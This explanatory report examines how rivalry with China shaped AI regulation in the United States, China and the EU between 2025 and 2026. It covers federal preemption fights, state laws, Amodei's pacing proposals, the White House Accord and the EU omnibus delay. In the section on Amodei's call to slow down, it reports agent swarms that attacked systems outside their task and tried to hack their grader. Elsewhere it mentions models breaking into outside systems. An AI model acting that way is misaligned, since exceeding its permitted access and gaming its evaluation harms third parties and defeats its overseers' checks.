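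### The attempts to overrule the states

Before the plan came out, Congress had rejected a much stronger measure. Republicans had tried to use preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz of Texas argued that companies facing 50 different sets of rules would lose ground to China.

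In the Senate, Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, then agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, saying it did not do enough to protect children and artists. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

Neither vote shows clearly how many legislators accepted the argument about China. House members were voting mainly on taxes, and one of them, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the clause was there. The 99 senators included Cruz, who no longer had a deal to defend, so the margin exaggerates the opposition. But the opposition was still broad, and included 40 state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors, who had written to Congress against the moratorium. Nearly all of these people presumably wanted the United States to stay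 ahead of China, but they did not accept that this required blocking state laws such as Tennessee's, which protects singers from imitations of their voices.

In November 2025, Republicans tried again, circulating new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump wrote on social media that China would easily catch up unless the United States had a single federal standard. Congressional leaders considered attaching the language to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but left it out.

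Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. In it, he described a race with "adversaries" for supremacy in AI and said that American companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

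The order did not cancel any state laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and opposes the policy, wrote that week that a president has no authority to do so. The administration's lawyers seem to have seen the same limit, since the administration went to court and asked Congress for a statute. In the order, Trump also told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, on most data center questions, or on what states buy for themselves.

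In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The FTC presented this as a matter of AI accuracy and consumer protection. It had little choice, because competition with China may be a reason to want preemption but isn't a legal ground for it. A court will ask whether the state's law conflicts with a law Congress has passed.

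Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before any court ruled on it. The law had required companies to take care that AI used in decisions about jobs, housing or credit did not discriminate. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado businesses had also complained about the old law, and legislators had already postponed it once, so federal pressure was at most part of the cause.

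In Congress, the main proposals have come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, Kelley noted in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

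The same two members are behind the FRONTIER Act, a bill that targets fewer state laws. As written, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI and protect minors. On November 19, Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. That would reverse the purpose of the 2025 moratorium.

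After four attempts in a year and a half, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, it was still unclear at the end of November 2026 whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress acted. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

### What California and New York require

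On September 29, 2025, within three months of the Senate's vote, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from frontier AI that the moratorium would have made unenforceable.

Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, Biden's old threshold, and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

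The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill much closer to California's law, and signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the legislature's version. The main duties begin in January 2027.

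Both laws are much weaker than a licensing system. Under SB 53, an AI company writes its own safety plan, and the state checks only that the company published the plan and followed it. The company can release a model that carries a fairly high risk if it decides the risk is acceptable and says so. No official has to approve the plan or the model beforehand.

Lawmakers have proposed stricter rules that have not become law, though not always because of China. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. In September 2025 US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring companies from releasing an advanced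 model without going through a federal evaluation programme. Congress has not passed their proposal, which comes close to licensing.

Congress did restrict AI when the victims were easy to identify. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Trump signed it in May. In June Texas, which is generally friendly to the technology industry, passed a law against building AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Nobody made much effort to argue that these laws would help China, and it is hard to see how they could.

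The federal government also cautiously returned to testing. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Trump signed an order on advanced AI in early June 2026, just before OpenAI proposed a federal framework. In August the White House met the large AI companies to settle the details. The resulting scheme lets companies submit a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The threshold that determines which models are covered is classified, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Biden had required companies to report their own test results, whereas Trump's scheme allowed the government to run the tests itself if the company agreed.

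### Amodei's call to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls on chips had until then "felt like all that was possible". He now wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

On September 12, Amodei went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to slow improvements in their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The incident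 did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

He did not want to halt training, and thought that the pause proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. Now, he believed, even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. His plan had a part for companies, a part for democracies and a part for the world:

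1. Companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others can check whether they keep their promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

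Governments have to help with the second step because some of the coordination would be "legally challenging". American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei took the rivalry into account in his proposal, saying that pacing could give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His opponents also thought the lead was important, but disagreed with him about whether his plan would preserve it. Bauschard considered their shared belief in the lead's importance "more asserted than demonstrated".

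### The replies from Washington

Trump answered the next day that the United States was leading China, "and frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He said "we can put guardrails", without saying which, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". Within days he said the call for a slowdown was a conspiracy that would benefit China, while Chinese state media called it an American plot to contain China, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

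Trump made two arguments, and only one depends on competition with China. The other is that the dangers won't materialise, which would leave no reason to slow down even without rivals. In terms of the previous section's game, Trump put the shared harm close to zero. A president who believes that would probably refuse a slowdown even if China agreed to one.

House Speaker Mike Johnson relied more heavily on the rivalry. He opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Amodei had not asked for a moratorium. Johnson also extended his argument from a moratorium to any hasty regulation, without saying what the rules would contain or how much delay they would cause. He did want "some guardrails" and proposed bringing the industry's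 leaders together in one room, but he offered no concrete measure. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said that Congress should act so that "we can slow down" and criticised Republicans for sending members home for the rest of September, but he didn't offer a concrete measure either.

A few days before Amodei's September essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

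After the essay came out, Bessent was more moderate. On September 15 he told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models of its own to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). At the start of October he criticised AI "alarmism" but conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). This concession is surprising from someone who thinks nothing else would matter if China pulled well ahead, but it makes sense if he feared an accident as well as a defeat.

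David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, did not use China as an argument in his reply. As Superville and Tang reported, he told the executives that they set the pace and could slow down by themselves. If they did not want superintelligence, he wrote, they could "agree not to build it". This argument has some force, because the executives run the companies they are warning about. But a company that stops alone loses customers to the others, and antitrust law makes it difficult for all of them to agree to stop. Sacks was asking companies to take the risk of holding back alone, which opponents of an American slowdown do not want the country to take.

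Some critics of the industry distrusted Amodei for the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself.

In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged in mid-September that major AI safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident, and a promise followed two weeks later.

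### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. He ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

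The companies made four commitments:

- to monitor their models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that models do not break into computer systems;
- to have an internal team check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check the same thing;
- to have an independent committee of the board oversee all of it.

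These were sensible promises for companies that had just disclosed a series of incidents in which their models broke into outside systems. The commitment to outside auditing goes beyond what California or New York requires. But the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no deadline or penalty, and doesn't limit what a company may build. The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

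Amodei and Sacks also read it differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that Sacks considered the matter settled.

### The November outline

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlining legislation. Companies would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing and auditing, with evaluators working inside their offices. The government could block training runs it found too risky. A company that built a much stronger model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help develop the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this wait a speed limit to prevent full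 recursive self-improvement.

Amodei again rejected a pause. He called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So rivalry limits what even Amodei, the best-known American advocate of slowing down, will ask for.

His outline would still be a large step beyond anything the country has adopted.

| Measure | Legal force | Who checks the company? | Could officials stop a model? |
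|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 to 2025 | Binding duty to report | The company, which sent in its own results | No |
| California's SB 53 | Law, with fines up to $1 million | The state, against the company's own plan | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, with fines up to $3 million | A new state office, from the company's reports | No |
| White House testing framework | Voluntary | Government testers, up to 30 days before release | No |
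| White House Accord | None | An outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| Amodei's outline | Proposed law | Outside testers, and evaluators inside the company | Yes, by blocking risky training |

Sacks called the outline "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026). That's a fair suspicion about any company that drafts its own regulation, and large companies can more easily pay for auditors than small ones can. But Amodei aimed the rules at frontier companies, which are all large, and a waiting period would hurt the company with the strongest model at least as much as its competitors. The objection would also be a better argument for having someone else write the rules than for having none.

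Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That was true of the White House, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported the September call. The next Congress was the more important audience. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that this could change in January.

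### The elections and the data centers

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3, 2026. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local contests. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and those that favoured safety rules did well, which suggests that ambitious politicians can support regulation without much electoral risk.

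The clearest votes on AI were about data centers. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers that day and sided against them almost every time, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

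State legislators had also been proposing restrictions on data centers at a record pace, after years of offering tax breaks to attract them. In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro ordered developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to get local approval first.

These restrictions on data centers are hard to reconcile with the theory that rivalry prevents regulation. Requiring a safety report doesn't reduce computing power, but a town that refuses a data center turns away computing power on which the American lead depends. If voters were weighing the race with China, they should have been most reluctant to adopt this kind of restriction. Trump had warned that opponents of data centers were endangering the lead, but candidates of both parties still avoided the subject or sided with the opponents. A town bears the noise and higher bills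 itself, while it shares any national advantage with 340 million other people. It can also assume that the company will build somewhere else, though that assumption fails if enough towns act on it.

Congress is better placed to weigh national interests, and from January it may pass a federal law. WilmerHale, a law firm, expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) think the election could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe, though they don't expect the patchwork of state laws to disappear. Democrats can investigate companies without Trump's consent, but to pass a law they need his signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump might sign a bill on testing that resembles the accord, but he would find it much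 harder to accept one that let officials block training runs.

### Which restrictions gave way

Rivalry with China seems to have done most to block a binding federal limit on the development of frontier AI. Trump and Johnson both cited China when they rejected a slowdown, and neither had to explain how a particular rule would make the country lose its lead. But such a limit might have failed even without the rivalry. Superville and Tang point out that even narrow attempts to regulate technology companies have failed in Congress for years, including many unrelated to a race.

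Federal oversight of AI developers was weaker than it might have been. Voluntary testing replaced compulsory reporting, and an administration that constantly invoked the race with China preferred developers' promises to laws. The rivalry affected state rules less directly. The administration used the race to justify suing states and threatening their funding, and Colorado then replaced its law. California and New York kept theirs, which suggests that the threats worked best where local businesses already disliked the law.

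Rules on sexual deepfakes, children and data centers have survived almost unchanged, and Trump exempted those on children and data centers from his campaign against state laws. Rules on safety reports have also survived so far. Opponents who cited competition with China had their best chance to block these rules in the summer of 2025, with a clause that would have suspended them for ten years, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected it.

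## How have China, the European Union and other countries responded?

The Chinese government regulates its AI companies, although American politicians who cite the race with China often talk as if it left them alone. Since August 2023, companies in China have needed official clearance before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. California adopted its much lighter law on frontier AI two years later. The EU, which trails both the United States and China in AI, passed a broader law than either and then postponed much of it.

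### China's first rules on chatbots

China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls the years from 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", when money was plentiful and regulation minimal. The rules that followed dealt with what people see online. At the end of 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other agencies issued rules on algorithms that recommend content. In November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the CAC published rules on deepfakes, including a requirement to label them. Neuillé, in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (2025), uses the deepfake rules as an example of how quickly AI rules go out of date.

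On April 11, 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published strict draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. Baidu, SenseTime and other Chinese companies commented on the draft, as did research institutes with government ties. On July 10, the CAC and six other agencies issued a much softer final version, the Interim Measures, which took effect on August 15. *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng), *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) and the law firm Cooley (2023) all compare the two texts and agree on the main changes.

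| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone serving "the public", left undefined | Only services open to the public in China; research and internal business use are exempt |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Every covered service | Only services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Company must ensure that it is true and accurate | Company must take effective measures to improve it |
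| Illegal output | Company must retrain the model within three months | Company must stop it, remove it and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, and whatever older laws provide |
| Profiling of users | Forbidden | No general ban |
| "Core socialist values" | Required of companies | Required of companies and users |

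The narrower scope matters most for competition with the United States. Under these rules, a Chinese laboratory can train a model, test it and sell it to factories without a security assessment. It needs one only when it opens a service to the public. Ending blanket licensing probably exempted fewer chatbots than the wording suggests, because a general chatbot with millions of users can presumably shape public opinion and so still needs an assessment. But the change still left much AI outside the system. Zhang cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024, of which only about 40 had official approval.

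The agencies kept almost all of the political controls. Chatbots still may not produce content that incites subversion or is otherwise forbidden, and companies have to report illegal output to the authorities. Sun and Zeng point out that the final version also let inspectors demand a company's actual training data and algorithms, which was tougher than the draft's request for descriptions.

### The case for strategic leniency

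Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, argued in an article that foreigners pay too much attention to the restrictive side of these rules. She described China's approach as strategically lenient. In her view, the rules offer the public little protection, and their main effect is "expressive", signaling to investors, officials and judges what the leadership wants.

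Investors needed reassurance because between 2020 and 2022 the Chinese government had punished its largest internet companies so harshly that their market value fell by more than $1 trillion. Youth unemployment had also passed 20% by June 2023. Under the final Measures, regulators were to be "tolerant and cautious", and they cleared eleven companies to launch services within about two weeks of August 15. By the end of that year, lawyers told Zhang, many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office instead of waiting for a licence. The Beijing Internet Court also supported the technology in November 2023, when it recognised copyright in an image that a man had made with AI. The presiding judge said afterwards that this would encourage people to use the technology.

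Zhang gives several reasons why the Chinese government would be lenient with AI companies. It invests in them, supplies them with data and buys their products, especially facial recognition. The economy was also weak, and AI had not yet caused the kind of harm that threatens political stability. American export controls on chips had intensified the rivalry with the United States, which made Beijing even less willing to slow its own companies.

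So rivalry is part of this explanation, but a government with a slumping economy and large stakes in the industry might have softened the draft without any rival. The leniency may also have been less deliberate than "strategic" implies. Zhang herself describes the July text as a compromise after intense negotiations between the CAC and ministries that wanted faster development, and such bargaining can produce a lenient rule that nobody planned. She expected the leniency to give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, which she did not try to measure, and warned that it could lead to serious accidents.

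Enforcement has since become somewhat firmer. When Zhang wrote, no regulator had used the AI rules to hold a Chinese AI company responsible for infringing anyone's rights. In mid-2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced action against three companies that had put generative AI services back online after it had ordered them to stop. Inspectors in the same campaign found a website that cloned a user's voice without consent and another that produced instructions for exposing people's private details. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) describes the Shanghai case as the first of its kind to be publicly disclosed. The three companies received orders to fix the problems and came under formal investigation. These measures were not severe, but they meant the rules were no longer only a signal.

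### Labels, companions and a missing law

China has kept adding rules. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures for AI-generated content, which took effect on September 1 of that year. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must attach a noticeable label and embed a second one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for these labels. The EU also requires AI-generated content to be marked, but companies whose systems were already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to comply, fifteen months later than companies in China.

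In October 2025 China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law to add provisions on AI's "safe and sound development", as CGTN's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) described them. One article promises state support for algorithms and computing power and also provides for ethics rules and risk monitoring. Chinese AI legislation typically combines promotion and control in this way.

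On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other agencies regulated AI companions, services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional contact. Some young Chinese users have had relationships with these companions for years and tell them things they have never told their families. According to a University of Cologne blog on AI regulation, no other country had adopted a national regulation specifically for these services, and Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. The rule restricts a popular consumer product to protect its users, and has little to do with protecting the Communist Party from criticism. China adopted it even though the government wants AI agents in almost universal use by 2030.

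China has made less progress on a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards one (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). It listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but in 2025 it replaced that entry with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's "sound development". Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, wrote that the change did not make the law less important or urgent. She argued that legislators often drop items from annual plans and pass them later, and that a general law had to fit together with rules on data, algorithms and particular sectors. In 2023 she had summed up the generative AI rules by saying that failing to develop is the greatest insecurity.

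Delegates to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, kept proposing a law on AI. In *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, Changhao found no meaningful news of it in the committees' 2025 reports. The State Council then returned to the subject in its plan for 2026, promising that "comprehensive legislation" would be "accelerated" (National Law Review translation). Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, repeated the promise at a press conference on November 3, 2026. Caixin's article on the announcement, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

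Geopolitechs reported in 2025 that some American companies were citing China's lack of a comprehensive AI law as a reason for the United States not to regulate strictly. The comparison is poor because the United States has no such law either, and Chinese agencies can impose binding rules on chatbots, labels and AI companions without one.

### Why a government that wants to lead still restricts AI

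The Chinese government has an obvious motive for controlling what AI tells people, because it fears losing control over public discussion. Zhang considers this fear the main reason for China's early AI rules. In 2018, years before chatbots were widely used, regulators had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores for circulating inappropriate content. Its owner, ByteDance, blamed an algorithm that recommended whatever users liked.

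Rivalry with the United States does little to weaken the Chinese Communist Party's motive to stop chatbots from criticising it, because such criticism from a chatbot in Shanghai does the Party the same damage whatever American companies do.

The rules also put Chinese AI companies at fairly little competitive disadvantage. A company that must filter its training data and test its models' answers has less time for other work, but its rivals inside China must do the same, and China blocks many foreign services that might otherwise compete with them. The rules mostly do not apply to a laboratory's research or its sales to businesses.

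Xi's own statements fit this division, since he wants companies to move quickly but also obey the rules. In January 2026 he told officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine and that China must not let it "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

Competition has not stopped China from regulating AI. Its rules cover what content models may give the public, whether people can recognise AI output, and how models interact with vulnerable users. None of the rules described here limits how capable a model may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it. China's chatbot rules are therefore not evidence that it would accept a cap on frontier development, and it has never imposed one on itself.

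The crackdown of 2020 to 2022, however, showed that Beijing will sometimes do great damage to its own technology companies when it thinks they have become too powerful, even during geopolitical competition. China's leadership can also reverse its leniency towards AI companies faster than an American president or the EU could reverse a similar policy.

### How the EU's AI Act works

The EU started from the opposite end, with one law for nearly all uses of AI. It adopted the AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), in June 2024. The duties depend mostly on what a system is for:

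- **Forbidden uses.** These include social scoring, systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm, and emotion recognition at work or school. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions.
- **High-risk uses.** One group consists of sensitive decisions, such as hiring, credit and school admissions. The other consists of AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Companies must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and show that the system meets the standards.
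- **Uses that might deceive.** People must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **General-purpose models.** Developers of models such as those behind ChatGPT must document them. For the most powerful, they must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, faces almost no new duties. The maximum fine, for a forbidden use, is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

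The EU's AI Act does not cover scientific research or systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments thus kept the uses of AI most obviously tied to geopolitical competition out of the law from the beginning. The Act's bans also apply only to uses of AI, so a company may build a model capable of scoring citizens' trustworthiness even though it may not sell a system for that purpose.

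Neuillé suggests that a government that lags in technology might regulate first in the hope of gaining influence by writing rules that others copy. The EU would be relying on the Brussels effect for this. Two years later, Europeans cited their technological lag as a reason to ease regulation.

### The turn to competitiveness

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force, Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely because it had missed the growth in digital technology, and he called for up to €800 billion of extra investment a year. Regulation was one of many problems he listed, along with expensive energy, small pools of investment capital and a fragmented market, but it was the one legislators could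 change at the least cost to their budgets.

The Commission moved gradually. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, on which it saw no prospect of agreement. In July dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, and the Commission publicly refused. In September Draghi said that the rules for high-risk systems should wait until their drawbacks were better understood. On November 19 the Commission gave way with its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the "digital omnibus" on AI because it amends several laws at once.

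The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were ready, with a final deadline in case the standards were never ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on June 16, 2026, and the member states followed on June 29. The law came into force on July 27, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) specifies which duties were delayed.

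| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and other uses | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Users of AI must disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Developers must mark AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 for systems already on sale; otherwise unchanged |
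| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The sixteen-month delay for hiring and credit systems is longer in practice, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin do not have to comply unless their makers change the design significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same version for years without meeting the requirements. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

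Legislators also softened some duties permanently. Companies that previously had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Most AI in machinery moves from the Act to the separate law on machine safety, which the Commission must bring up to a comparable level of protection by August 2028.

Other changes made the Act stricter. The new ban on sexual images makes it illegal to sell a system designed to "undress" people. It also covers general image generators that predictably produce such pictures, if their makers have not taken reasonable precautions. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received wider powers over AI systems that companies build on their own models. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover until the company cooperates. The National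 Law Review warned companies not to read the changes to the Act as a broad pause on AI regulation.

### Was the delay about the race?

Legislators wrote 47 recitals to explain the omnibus, none of which mentions China, the United States or a race. They gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, many countries had not yet set up the authorities meant to supervise companies, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. They mentioned competitiveness only when discussing how to help companies that must comply with several laws at once.

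This explanation has some merit. A manufacturer that has to prove its system is accurate and robust needs to know how officials will measure accuracy and robustness, and in the summer of 2026 the standards did not exist. But the EU could have published provisional guidance and enforced the rules gently for a year. It chose to delay them instead, in a political climate that Draghi, the companies and the Trump administration had all helped to create.

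The omnibus looks more like relief for existing European industry than an attempt to win a race to superintelligence. It delayed the rules on hiring tools, credit scoring and medical devices but left in place the rules on general-purpose models, which Europeans would have relaxed first if they had wanted above all to catch up in frontier AI. Europe has very few companies that build frontier models, and the rules on such models fall mainly on American ones. Thousands of European companies make machines and medical equipment or buy software to sort job applications.

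### What EU leaders discussed in Dublin

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin on November 13, 2026. They heard from Arthur Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, who have very different concerns, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*. Mensch runs Mistral, the French company that is Europe's best-known developer of AI models. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has spent the past few years warning that AI could escape human control.

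Much of the discussion was about money and dependence. According to a note prepared for the meeting, Europe buys computing power, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models from abroad (summarised in EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026)). Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological sovereignty. The seven planned gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, or 6% of that sum, and Stanciuc described even that plan as stalling.

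António Costa, who chaired the meeting, also stressed supervision and international cooperation and said that leaders would return to AI safety in February 2027, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted faster decisions and more computing power, capital and customers for European companies. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported that at the end of the month the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China.

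European leaders seem at least as worried about depending on American companies as about being beaten by Chinese ones. Looser rules would do little to reduce that dependence, because they would make selling AI products easier for OpenAI and Google as well as for European companies.

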